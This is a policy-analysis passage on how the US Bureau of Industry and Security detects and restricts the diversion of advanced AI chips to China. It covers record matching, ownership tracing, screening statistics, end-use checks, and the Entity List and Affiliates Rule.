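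Names alone are an unreliable way to match records. A Chinese name can have several spellings in the Roman alphabet, and a company may trade under unrelated names in Chinese and English. BIS treats suspicious differences between the English and other-language versions of a customer's website as a warning sign. Because names vary in these ways, matching software commonly compares several details at once and gives each a weight.

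A match on something rare should count for more than a match on something common. Two companies that pay from the same bank account are almost certainly connected, but companies that share an address may only have used the same formation agent, who may have registered thousands of companies there. A shared freight agent is weak evidence if it is a global carrier and much stronger evidence if it is a two-person firm with four customers.

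Errors can spread through a network. If an analyst mistakes two people called Wei Zhang for one, every company connected with the second person joins the first one's network, and further searches bring in companies connected with those. Missing a true link makes one large ring look like several small ones that hardly seem worth investigating.

Matching records works only if someone has access to all of them. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which BIS and the Justice Department set up in 2023, puts agents from BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations in teams with prosecutors. By January 2024 it had teams in 14 locations, and analysts from several agencies supported them from Washington. Peters told Congress in February 2026 that violators were using "increasingly complex international networks" and that BIS planned to invest in advanced analytics, which he expected would help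 produce more leads.

### Tracing ownership

Under the headquarters test, whether a chip sale needs a licence depends on who ultimately owns the buyer, so a Malaysian buyer with a Chinese ultimate parent needs one. An analyst looks up the buyer's shareholders, then their shareholders, and so on until the chain reaches a person, a government or a company whose owners are secret. A careful smuggler will make sure the chain ends at a company with secret owners, so that the analyst can't trace it further.

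At that point analysts have to rely on facts outside the share register, such as who controls the bank account, who lent the purchase money and where the managers live. In October 2025 the Office of Senator Cotton published a letter citing press reports that Megaspeed's executives were mostly based in China. If correct, the reports would suggest, but not prove, that the company's real headquarters were there too.

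A customer can also control a company without owning any of it. If a Chinese customer lends a Thai company the money for its servers and then rents all of them, the customer may make every important decision. An ownership search would find only the Thai shareholders, so analysts also need the loan and rental contracts.

BIS tells sellers to treat a buyer's failure to disclose where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered as a warning sign, along with being unable to find this out themselves. Some honest private companies also dislike revealing their investors, but a seller can refuse to ship until it has that information.

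### Comparing an order with its buyer

An electricity supply is harder to fake than a business plan. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 such servers need up to about 10 megawatts, not counting cooling. If a company orders 1,000 for a building with a 2-megawatt connection, at most 200 can run there at full power, and the company should be able to explain where the other 800 will go. BIS therefore advises sellers to get written confirmation that a data centre has enough power, cooling and space.

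Too little power to run the chips a data centre has bought suggests that they are going somewhere else. If the power supply is large, the concern is that the owner will rent computing power to Chinese companies, and BIS recommends extra scrutiny of data centres that can run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers. Checking the power supply therefore cannot rule out a violation at a large data centre, which may hold every chip it bought and still have a forbidden customer.

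Investigators can also compare an order with the buyer's premises and finances. BIS's warning signs include a home address for an order too big for personal use, and a supposed user whose address is that of a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. The letter from Cotton's office cites reports of near-empty Megaspeed offices and of chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Boxed chips may be awaiting shipment to China, or the building may not be ready for them, and investigators would have to visit to find out.

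Nvidia's lawyer maintains that Megaspeed raised no "red flags" when Nvidia reviewed it as a customer, although Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). The unclear ownership is harder to excuse than the lack of revenue, because the need for a licence can depend on who owns the buyer. A new data-centre company earns nothing until its machines are running, but a seller can still ask who is paying for the chips.

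Many of the published warning signs also fit honest companies. BIS's list includes both customers who received no advanced chips before October 2022 and customers who received some before then and bought many more afterward. Demand for AI chips surged worldwide after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so these two signs describe much of the legitimate market. FinCEN and BIS acknowledge in their 2023 notice that no single financial warning sign necessarily indicates wrongdoing, and they advise banks to consider all the circumstances.

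### Ranking the suspects

BIS must rank its suspects because its agents cannot investigate everyone who shows a warning sign. In 2024 Kurland testified that BIS analysts and agents set priorities by the technology, the user and the intended use. For chips, the size of the order also matters, because a suspected smuggler buying 5,000 chips may deserve attention before an obvious one buying five. The ranking also depends on how likely each suspect is to be guilty. When smugglers are rare, most buyers who show a warning sign may be innocent.

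Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 foreign companies buy AI chips and 100 of them divert the chips. A screening test flags 80% of the diverters (its hit rate) and 5% of the honest buyers (its false-alarm rate). The test therefore flags 80 diverters and 495 honest buyers, so only about 14% of the 575 flagged companies are diverting chips.

Suppose analysts check those 575 companies for a second, independent sign, with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It appears in 56 of the 80 diverters and about 25 of the 495 honest companies. The share of diverters rises to about 69% among the companies that show this sign.

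| Group in the invented example | Diverters | Honest buyers | Share diverting chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Buyers with the first sign | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Buyers with both signs | 56 | about 25 | 69% |

The same result follows from the odds. The starting odds are 1 to 99, one diverter for every 99 honest buyers. The first sign is 16 times as common among diverters (80% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 16 to 99. The second is 14 times as common among diverters, so it raises the odds to 224 to 99, a probability of about 69%.

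Visiting the 81 companies on the shorter list is realistic, whereas visiting all 575 would equal two-fifths of the roughly 1,440 end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal 2024. But requiring both signs means missing 44 of the 100 diverters. Flagging every company with either sign would catch 94 diverters, but it would also flag about 965 honest companies, so only 9% of the flagged companies would be diverters.

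The certainty BIS needs depends on what it plans to do. A 14% chance of diversion may justify asking the seller a few questions, because this does little harm to an honest customer. Blacklisting a company on the same evidence would usually punish an innocent one. Even a 69% chance falls far short of what a prosecutor needs.

### When the warning signs overlap

The jump from 14% to 69% requires the two signs to be independent among honest buyers and among diverters, so that within each group, a buyer with one sign is no more likely to have the other. Real warning signs often aren't independent. BIS lists both a recent incorporation date and a minimal website as things to check, but new companies tend to have minimal websites whether or not they smuggle chips.

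Suppose that half of the 495 honest companies with the first sign also have the second, because both signs mostly pick out new businesses. The list then contains about 248 honest companies and 56 diverters, so only 18% of the companies listed are diverters. If the second sign just repeats the first, the figure stays at 14%. An analyst who assumed the signs were independent would still put it at 69% and might recommend action against a group of mostly innocent companies.

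Matching records can all come from one source. A buyer's false address may appear on its order form, in its bank's files and on a customs entry, and an analyst could mistake the match for confirmation even though the buyer supplied the address each time. Two intelligence reports may also rest on the same informant. Analysts do better to combine facts with different origins, such as a bank's record of who paid and a power company's record of the building's electrical connection.

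The other numbers in the calculation are also uncertain. Nobody knows how many buyers are diverting chips. If only 10 of the 10,000 were, fewer than 2% of the companies with the first sign would be guilty, and only about 18% of those with both. Nobody can measure a screen's hit rate directly, because the smugglers it misses aren't counted. A screen built from past convictions will probably seem better than it is, since it detects the methods of people who got caught.

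### Why shell companies are easy to replace

In many places a smuggler can register a company within days for a few hundred dollars. Investigators may spend months gathering enough information to put that company on the Entity List, and the smuggler can then register another under a new name. A seller who checks the list won't find the new name there.

The people and money behind a shell company take longer to replace than the company itself. A new firm needs a bank account that can receive tens of millions of dollars without the bank questioning the transfers. It also needs a freight agent who will falsify labels and keep quiet, and someone suppliers already trust. A smuggler who has these contacts will want to reuse them, so the same director or freight agent is likely to turn up behind the next shell company.

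The money is especially hard to disguise because the chips are expensive. Malaysian import records imply a price of about $45,000 per GB300, so 1,000 of them cost about $45 million. A shell company with no revenue has to get that money from someone else, often the real customer. In the Hao Global case, investigators traced more than $50 million in funding to China, according to Newsio.

Payments can also connect companies that never appear on the same shipping record. A 2023 indictment, which Kurland summarised for the Senate, accuses the Iranian importer Mehdi Khoshghadam of using front companies in China and Malaysia to pay an American supplier of electrical cables and connectors. The goods allegedly went to Hong Kong and then to Iran. Tracing the payments would lead an analyst to companies in China and Malaysia that the Hong Kong delivery address alone might not reveal.

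If BIS records these links between people, accounts and companies, a new shell company can attract suspicion with its first order, because its director or bank account is already in the files. Smugglers can respond by hiring new nominees or passing the money through more accounts, but this takes time and adds fees, and each additional helper might talk to investigators.

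## Inspecting chips abroad

When a director's name or a bank account links a new buyer to an old smuggling case, BIS still has to find out whether the chips are at the location listed in the paperwork. The surest way is often an end-use check, which means sending someone to look.

### Before and after shipment

A pre-licence check takes place while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is still deciding on an application, and can stop a sale. A post-shipment verification, BIS explains, confirms what happened to goods that have already left, whether or not the sale needed a licence. The result can still count against the buyer's next application.

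Almost all checks happen after shipment. Of the 1,840 checks the Bureau of Industry and Security completed in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, only 54 were pre-licence checks, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The total was more than a quarter higher than the year before. Export Control Officers carried out about 88% of the checks. With roughly 12 officers, that is about 135 checks each, or two to three a week, for goods of every kind.

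The November 2026 rule may make pre-licence checks more common, because selling AI servers to a Malaysian cloud company now normally requires a licence application.

### Choosing whom to visit

Specialists in the Office of Enforcement Analysis use shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports to choose inspection targets. The most detailed public account of their work is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). The audit covers checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, not checks on chips bound for China, but the same office selects the targets for both.

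The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who chose those checks. Most did not know about or use the document that defines a high-risk transaction. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. The specialists sifted millions of records by hand, using spreadsheets. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain systems and relied on data that colleagues had extracted.

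The audit also criticised BIS for checking less than 1% of the items exported each year. BIS objected that most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that farm products, for example, hardly need a national-security inspection. The objection is fair, and the percentage is of little use for assessing chip inspections. But BIS also rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would encourage staff to rush. So there is no public standard for judging whether 1,840 checks are enough.

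### What happens on a visit

American officers have no power to search buildings abroad, so they need the company to let them in and the host government to allow the visit. The specialist notifies the government, the company or both, and the American embassy helps arrange a date. Some governments send their own people, as Singapore did at Megaspeed. Agents who fly in from the United States do so under the Bureau of Industry and Security's Sentinel Program.

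Before the visit, the specialist asks the exporter for the licence and its conditions, the invoice, the shipping papers and a description or photographs of the goods. The officer compares these with what is on site. For AI servers, a thorough officer would check whether the building has enough power and cooling, match serial numbers against the seller's list, watch the machines run and read the buyer's purchase and customer records.

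Matching every serial number in a large data centre could take days, so an officer might check only a sample. If 100 of 1,000 servers are fake and the officer picks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is about 88%. If the data centre's manager picks the 20, finding no fakes proves very little.

The officer then recommends one of three grades, and a supervisor in Washington decides. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying with the rules. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to someone else. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, for instance because nobody could find the company.

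The annual report does not give the share of checks in each grade. The inspector general published the grades for the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus:

| Grade | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Share over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 143 | 401 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | 2 | 36 | 6% |
| Unverified | 29 | 65 | 14% |

BIS cited these results as proof that checks work, since almost 20% were not favourable. But that share includes incomplete visits, which are not detected violations, so the 6% is the better measure of what the officers found. Neither figure shows how common diversion is, because the specialists were looking for risky buyers. The grades may also be unreliable. The auditors examined 157 of the checks and found that 111 files lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. For seven checks, the specialists could not produce any documents, not even the officer's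 report of the trip.

### After a failed check

After an unfavourable grade, the specialist should open an investigative lead and put the company on an internal Watch List, which brings closer scrutiny of later licence applications. An unverified grade should also put the company on the Watch List, and BIS may add it to the public Unverified List. eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* gives three examples of grounds for a public listing: the company can't show what became of the goods, BIS can't locate or contact the company, or the company's government prevents the check.

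The Unverified List restricts sales to a company without banning them, and being listed is not a finding of guilt. Sellers can't use licence exceptions, which let them ship some controlled goods without applying for a licence. Even when a sale needs no licence, the seller must first get a signed statement in which the buyer promises not to divert the goods and to cooperate with checks on any goods from the past five years. A company gets off the list by passing a check or, in limited cases where its government won't cooperate, by proving its legitimacy another way. In September 2024 the list had nearly 100 companies and institutions from mainland China and Hong Kong, and 31 from the United Arab Emirates, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024).

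Chung thinks the signed statements are easy to game, and a smuggler who falsifies customs forms will presumably sign a false statement too. The statements add little to the controls on chip sales to China, because those sales need a licence anyway. They mattered more for Thai or Malaysian buyers whose purchases needed no licence before November 2026.

BIS often failed to follow up on the Russia-related checks. The inspector general found no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable results. Of the 94 unverified companies, BIS never added 15 to the Watch List and added 19 only after the auditors asked about them. It put just eight on the Unverified List. One company had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody submitted the nomination, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

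### From the Unverified List to the Entity List

Since 2008, a company that obstructs a check by refusing access or giving false information has risked being added to the Entity List, according to a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In October 2022, BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* extended that risk to companies whose governments obstruct checks, making a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" a ground for listing.

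A policy memorandum issued the same day set the timetable, which the law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. If a check has not taken place within 60 days of the request, BIS begins adding the company to the Unverified List. If the host government is still preventing the check 60 days after the listing, BIS asks the End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that controls the Entity List, to consider adding the company. The committee can decline. An innocent company could be referred to the committee about four months after a request it had no power to grant, which gives it a strong reason to lobby its government to allow the check.

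### China's record

All 31 parties that BIS added to the Unverified List that day were Chinese. Former BIS officials say China's commerce ministry had long obstructed end-use checks (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*, 2022). Kurland said in January 2024 that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the policy, and that BIS had completed over 130 in the year after it (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*, 2024).

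His statement that there were no checks seems to conflict with the October 2022 rule, which also removed nine Chinese parties from the list because BIS had verified them. A few visits may have taken place earlier that year, or BIS may have accepted other proof.

Cooperation improved quickly. Within weeks, listed Chinese organisations were contacting American officials to arrange checks, according to unnamed sources cited by Che Pan of the South China Morning Post. In December 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security took a net 25 Chinese parties off its restricted lists after successful checks. It moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because checks on them were still impossible, according to its *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022).

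The Star reports that Matthew Axelrod, then the head of Export Enforcement, attributed the change to Beijing's wish to keep Chinese companies off both lists. China's Covid lockdowns had also made visits difficult, so their end may explain part of the rise. But it can't easily explain the December removals, because China abandoned its lockdown policy only that month and BIS had probably made most of the visits by then.

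The number of visits does not measure their quality. A House committee complained that every check in China needs Chinese approval and must take place within 180 days of shipment, while officers elsewhere may have up to five years, according to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a law-firm summary. If those terms still apply, a Chinese buyer of licensed H200s could keep the chips in place for six months and then pass them on with little risk of an American check.

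At a House hearing in 2026, Peters testified that he had "not yet seen evidence" of China blocking requests for extended periods, according to New Kerala (2026). The threat of being added to the Entity List, which produced this cooperation, may be weaker now. By July 2026, new additions had been frozen for eight months, according to Legis1, and critics blamed trade diplomacy with Beijing. A Chinese company that doesn't expect to be listed has less reason to press its government to allow a visit.

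Beijing's consent to inspections matters mainly for chips that BIS has licensed for China. When smugglers route servers through Malaysia, the paperwork lists a Malaysian buyer, so the BIS officer goes to Malaysia and needs that country's cooperation. If the servers end up in a data centre in Shenzhen, BIS would normally have no export record to justify asking to visit it.

### How a smuggler can pass

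Advance notice of an inspection gives a smuggler time to borrow servers, bring some back from another warehouse or rehearse a story. Smugglers may also show inspectors replicas, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. A label on a metal case shows little about the chips inside, so a better test is to switch the machine on and check which components it reports, though smugglers can alter that information too. Timing a demanding calculation would be harder to fake, but an officer who makes two or three visits a week may not have the technical skill or the hours to do it.

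Even an honest favourable grade applies only to the day of the visit. AI chips stay useful for years, and they can be moved the next day. BIS can return, but each repeat visit takes time that an officer could have spent on an unchecked company. Chung wants continuous monitoring instead of one-off checks, and some proposals would have the chips confirm their location electronically.

Inspecting the hardware can't reveal who is using it remotely. The chips can be genuine, running and in the right building while the customer using them is in Beijing. Since the November 2026 rule, officers have had to ask who the customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, so there should be files to inspect, along with contracts and payment records. But a Chinese company can rent computing power through a shell company, just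 as it can buy chips through one.

### Intelligence before and after a visit

BIS can use intelligence to decide which building to visit and when. Suppose customs records show 200 servers arriving at a warehouse in Johor, and an intercepted message reveals that they will leave on Friday. An officer who visits on Thursday can record the serial numbers, which will identify the servers if they turn up in China. If the visit happens the following week, the servers may be gone, and any explanation for their absence may be hard to disprove.

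BIS already uses some intelligence in this way. Specialists told the inspector general that other offices gave them names of companies for "intelligence-related" checks, and BIS confirmed that it had no standard procedure for this. The need for secrecy also limits what BIS can do. When it requests a visit, the host government learns that the United States is interested in a particular company, and the company may find out too. BIS could disguise its interest by including the company in a round of routine visits, but this would take up more of the officer's time.

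Chung would go further and use intelligence to identify companies with ties to the Chinese government and add them to the Unverified List. The current rule lets BIS list a company only when BIS can't satisfactorily complete a check. BIS would therefore have to either change the rule or use the intelligence to choose which companies to check and list those it couldn't verify.

The visit also gives analysts photographs, serial numbers, the names of the people who answered questions and their account of where the goods went, which they can compare with bank and shipping records. If the company has vanished, they can ask who collected the goods from its address. If an intelligence agency is already watching when the company receives notice of a check, a call to borrow the servers may reveal who really has them.

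Analysts can use this material later only if they can find it. The inspector general found that some specialists kept emails, invoices and research outside the bureau's case system, where the records could be lost when those specialists left.

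## How information becomes an Entity List entry

An inspector's report, a bank record and an intercepted message may all support the same proposal to put a company on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the list in February 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and later widened it, notably through a rule that expanded the grounds for listing (BIS, 2008). A listing restricts what suppliers may sell to a company, but it does not freeze the company's money and is not a criminal conviction.

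### The legal test

The government may list a foreign company if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This test is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, which also lets the government list anyone acting on such a company's behalf.

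"Articulable" means an official must be able to state the facts, so a hunch is not enough. Suppose that a Malaysian reseller's director used to run a listed company, that its building has too little power for the servers it ordered, and that the money came from Shenzhen. An official could state all three facts, and together they would probably meet the test, even though none of them proves the reseller diverted anything.

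The regulation does not express "reasonable cause" as a percentage. American lawyers know its phrase "specific and articulable facts" from *Terry v. Ohio*, a 1968 case in which the Supreme Court let police stop and frisk a suspect on less evidence than an arrest requires. The comparison is rough, but it suggests a standard far below the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction.

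The regulation's examples of grounds for listing include support for terrorism, arms transfers and obstruction of an end-use check. The broadest is conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR, if officials believe that reviewing the company's purchases in advance would help prevent violations. BIS can therefore list a company before it can show that any chips have been diverted. In November 2026 it listed Megaspeed and six other companies over a "significant risk" of diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS did not state in the notice that a diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes.

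BIS cannot use this regulation to list Americans, so it needs other tools against an American reseller who supplies a smuggling ring.

### Who votes and who publishes

The End-User Review Committee decides whether to add an entity to the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Any member department can propose a listing to the chair, who circulates the proposal to the others. The committee then has 30 days to vote unless every member agrees to wait.

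Adding a company takes a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out these rules and the appeals process. A department that disagrees with a decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, whose members are cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. If the committee that votes on entries cannot reach a majority in time, for example because its four permanent members split two against two, the proposal goes to the Advisory Committee automatically.

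The committee also decides which goods will need a licence and how BIS will review applications. BIS staff then draft the entry and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules. The committee's decision counts as clearance from every member department, so a department that voted against the entry can't hold it up by objecting to the draft.

The 30 days start only when the chair circulates the proposal. Supplement No. 5 sets no deadline for circulating it or for publishing the entry after the vote. Either step can therefore be delayed for months without breaking the procedure.

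### How secret reporting supports a listing

No intelligence agency has a vote on the committee. State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury each have at least one office that belongs to the intelligence community, and they can bring the community's reports to the discussion. Commerce, which chairs the committee, has no such office. If a dispute reaches the Export Administration Review Board, intelligence officials have a seat but no vote, because Executive Order 12981 made the Director of Central Intelligence a non-voting member.

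BIS doesn't publish the proposals, so outsiders can't tell how many depend on classified reports. Proposals can rely on such reports because the legal test requires facts but doesn't require them to be public or usable in court.

Suppose an agency intercepts a message in which a reseller in Johor promises 40 servers to a customer in Shenzhen. An analyst with the right clearance can search trade records and company registries for signs of the same deal. If the analyst finds them, the proposal can cite the open records, and the message mainly helps persuade the committee that it is reading those records correctly. Otherwise, the committee can still vote based on the message alone, but BIS then has to describe its reasons vaguely enough that the reseller can't work out who intercepted it.

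Chung argues that better intelligence would make listings narrower as well as more numerous. If BIS could show that a particular company worked for China's military or security services, it would have less need for broad restrictions, and the officials who promote American exports would have less to object to. This seems right for companies with clear government ties, but a commercial smuggler who sells to anyone may have no such ties.

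### From a chip in a Huawei processor to a listing

The January 2025 listing of Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, began with a disclosure by its supplier TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. In autumn 2024, TSMC told the US government that chips it had made had ended up in Huawei's AI processors, according to Fortune's *US to TSMC* (2024). Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019.

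Unnamed sources told Reuters that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after finding that a Sophgo chip matched one in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor (The Korea Times, 2024). Reuters could not determine how the chip got into the Huawei processor. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei, BusinessWorld reports.

In November the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter restricting its sales of advanced chips to Chinese customers. About two months later the committee approved listing Sophgo and 15 other companies. Of the 16, 14 are in China and two are in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) took effect on 16 January.

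BIS gave its reasons for all 16 companies in one paragraph. It alleged that they were helping to develop advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes, that they supplied Chinese public security bodies, and that they posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". The paragraph does not mention TSMC, the matching chip or any particular shipment. In a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), BIS added that the companies were acting "at the behest of Beijing", but gave no evidence for that either.

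The licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, and applications face a presumption of denial. A footnote to each entry extends the requirement to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology, which matters for a company that has its chips made in Taiwan. Goods already on their way could still be delivered under the old rules until 18 February.

The notice also appears to contain an error. The committee approved adding "Chengdu Suanfeng Technology", but the entry names "Chengdu Suanze Technology" and gives no alias. A seller who searched the new entries for the first name would not have found the company.

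### Why the published reasons are short

On the same day, BIS listed ten companies belonging to Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, with an even shorter explanation. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) states that they advance China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a "factual basis", a claim that is hard to assess because BIS has published almost no details.

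Secrecy is one likely reason these explanations are so short. A detailed account could reveal an informant or show other smugglers which records to falsify. But the procedure would allow short notices even without secrets to protect, because the committee must identify the part of the EAR that justifies a listing but does not have to publish its evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets BIS add companies without first inviting public comments, so BIS does not have to prepare a public case and answer objections.

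BIS gives companies no warning before listing them, because a company that learned in October that it might be listed in January could spend three months stocking up on chips.

### Getting off the list

A listed company can ask the committee's chair in writing to remove or change its entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates that such a request takes 15 hours to prepare, although a company whose business depends on the answer will probably spend far longer. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the activity that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. The committee reviews the whole list every year, according to BIS.

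All the member departments must agree to a removal, but if one dissents, a department that favours removal can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which does not need to be unanimous. The company itself cannot make this appeal. The committee's answer is final, and the usual appeals procedure in the EAR does not apply.

Listed companies also have little recourse in court. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from the court review that applies to most federal agencies, though a company can still argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers. Changji Esquel, a textile company that BIS had listed over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, tried this argument, but in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend its listing.

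Some removal requests succeed. The notice that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organisations after a request. BIS said the removal would support energy cooperation with India and carry out a commitment between the two countries' leaders. In November 2025 BIS removed one Chinese entity in a case involving Arrow Electronics, an American distributor. Caixin (2025) reported that Arrow received approval to resume normal business ten days after taking action. Diplomatic support or a large American business partner may therefore help more than evidence about past conduct, though two cases are too few to be sure.

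### Faster tools

BIS can write to a seller to impose a licence requirement without publishing a listing. It may do this for a particular shipment that looks like a way around an existing listing. It may also do it for sales to a buyer that seems to be a front for a listed company, or to one that meets the legal test for listing but is not yet on the list. Exporters call these "is informed" letters. Officials can also give the notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days.

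Such a letter applies only to the company that receives it. If BIS writes to one distributor about a suspected front in Johor, the front can try another distributor. To prevent that, BIS would have to write to each possible supplier or list the front publicly.

The November 2024 letter to TSMC was much broader because it covered a type of chip, namely certain designs at 7 nanometres and below, a measure of how advanced the manufacturing process is. TSMC told affected customers that it would stop shipments the following Monday, according to an unnamed Reuters source. A letter can work well when almost all buyers of a product depend on one manufacturer, but it works less well for finished servers, which many resellers stock.

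A temporary denial order is harsher than an Entity List entry. The head of Export Enforcement can issue one without hearing from the target if it is necessary to prevent an "imminent" violation, which can mean one that is either about to happen or likely. The order bars the target from taking part in any transaction involving goods covered by the EAR, and everyone else from supplying those goods to the target. It can also name an American. In 2022, BIS used these orders against Russian airlines that were flying American-made aircraft in breach of the controls.

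| Tool | Who decides | Who must comply | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry | End-User Review Committee, by majority | Anyone supplying the listed company | Until the committee removes it |
| "Is informed" letter | Senior BIS officials or the committee | The company that receives the letter | Until BIS withdraws or replaces it |
| Temporary denial order | Head of Export Enforcement | The target and anyone dealing with it | Up to 180 days, renewable |

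A temporary denial order is severe, but its target can appeal to an administrative law judge, who makes a recommendation to the head of BIS. A company on the Entity List does not get such a hearing.

### The Affiliates Rule

Before September 2025, a listing did not cover related companies that were "legally distinct" from the listed company. It covered the company's branches in the same country, even those under another name, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore set up a subsidiary and keep buying through it until BIS listed the subsidiary too.

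The Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), extended each listing to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Indirect stakes count, as do the combined stakes of several listed parties. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury, which has long applied it to financial sanctions.

Suppose a listed company, A, owns 30% of a Thai data-centre company and another listed company, B, owns 25%. Neither owns half, but together they own 55%, so the rule covers the Thai company whether or not A and B are related. If BIS normally refuses licences for A but considers those for B case by case, it treats the Thai company as strictly as A.

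The rule also applies down a chain of companies. If the Thai company owns half of a Malaysian one, the rule covers the Malaysian company too, even though A and B's combined indirect share of it is only 27.5% (55% of 50%). This is because the rule treats the Thai company as if it were listed when counting the Malaysian company's owners.

| Owners of the buyer | Share that counts | Does the rule cover the buyer? |
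|---|---|---|
| A 30%, B 25%, unlisted investors 45% | 55% | Yes |
| The Thai company 50%, unlisted investors 50% | 50% | Yes |
| A 30%, B 19%, unlisted investors 51% | 49% | No, but the seller should investigate |
| A 30%, unlisted investors 70% | 30% | No, but the seller should investigate |

A seller who knows that a listed company owns part of a buyer, but not how much, has to determine the size of the stake, apply for a licence or identify an exception. BIS expected the main change to produce only about 170 extra licence applications a year. The larger burden would fall on sellers, who would have to research the owners of many buyers they could supply without a licence.

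The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and applied for six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea. According to the law firm Blank Rome, China had agreed at those talks to suspend its new restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. When the year ended, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. On the same day, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American entities, also for two months, and attributed the decision to the trade talks.

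The Affiliates Rule will therefore return in January unless BIS acts again. Until then, the Thai company in the example faces no Entity List restrictions unless BIS lists it by name. The headquarters test might not stop the company from buying advanced chips either, because a seller might struggle to tell whether a company with owners at 30% and 25% has an ultimate parent.

### New names for old companies

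An obvious weakness of a list of names is that shell companies are easy to replace. BIS acknowledged this when it introduced the Affiliates Rule, explaining that it had often had to publish more rules to add the affiliates of listed companies.

Besides the suspended rule, BIS has other ways to cover companies that use different names or set up new shell companies. Entries include known aliases, and the entry for Sophgo's main company has four. BIS can also list an address without a company name when several listed companies use it or when BIS doesn't know who operates there. In October 2025 it added 26 companies and three addresses, according to International Trade Insights. Exports to a new shell company at one of those addresses need a licence from the company's first day.

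An address entry also affects innocent tenants, especially where a formation agent has registered hundreds of companies in one office, and a smuggler can evade it by renting another office. The Affiliates Rule would be similarly easy to evade for an owner willing to cut its stake to 49% or hide it behind a nominee. BIS asked for comments on a lower threshold, which would help with owners who cut their stakes but not with those who use nominees.

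These measures make evasion slower and more expensive, but they have value only if BIS keeps adding names. According to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), a list that stops growing covers fewer and fewer of the relevant companies as smuggling networks change intermediaries. Even an outdated list still has some use against sellers. Of the seven export enforcement actions CSIS had counted in 2026 by the time it wrote, six arose from Entity List violations.

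### Contesting secret grounds

A company that doesn't know why BIS listed it can't easily prove BIS wrong. Sophgo can deny dealing with Huawei, but it can't rebut a shipping record it has never seen. Its request for removal would go to the same committee that listed it, and the committee could refuse without disclosing the record. A company listed because of an intelligence error, such as confusion with a similarly named company, could therefore stay listed even after requesting removal.

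Defenders of the system can reply that a listing is not a punishment. A foreign company has no right to buy American technology, and the government often has to act on risks it cannot yet prove. Publishing its evidence could also make it lose the source that would reveal the next front company.

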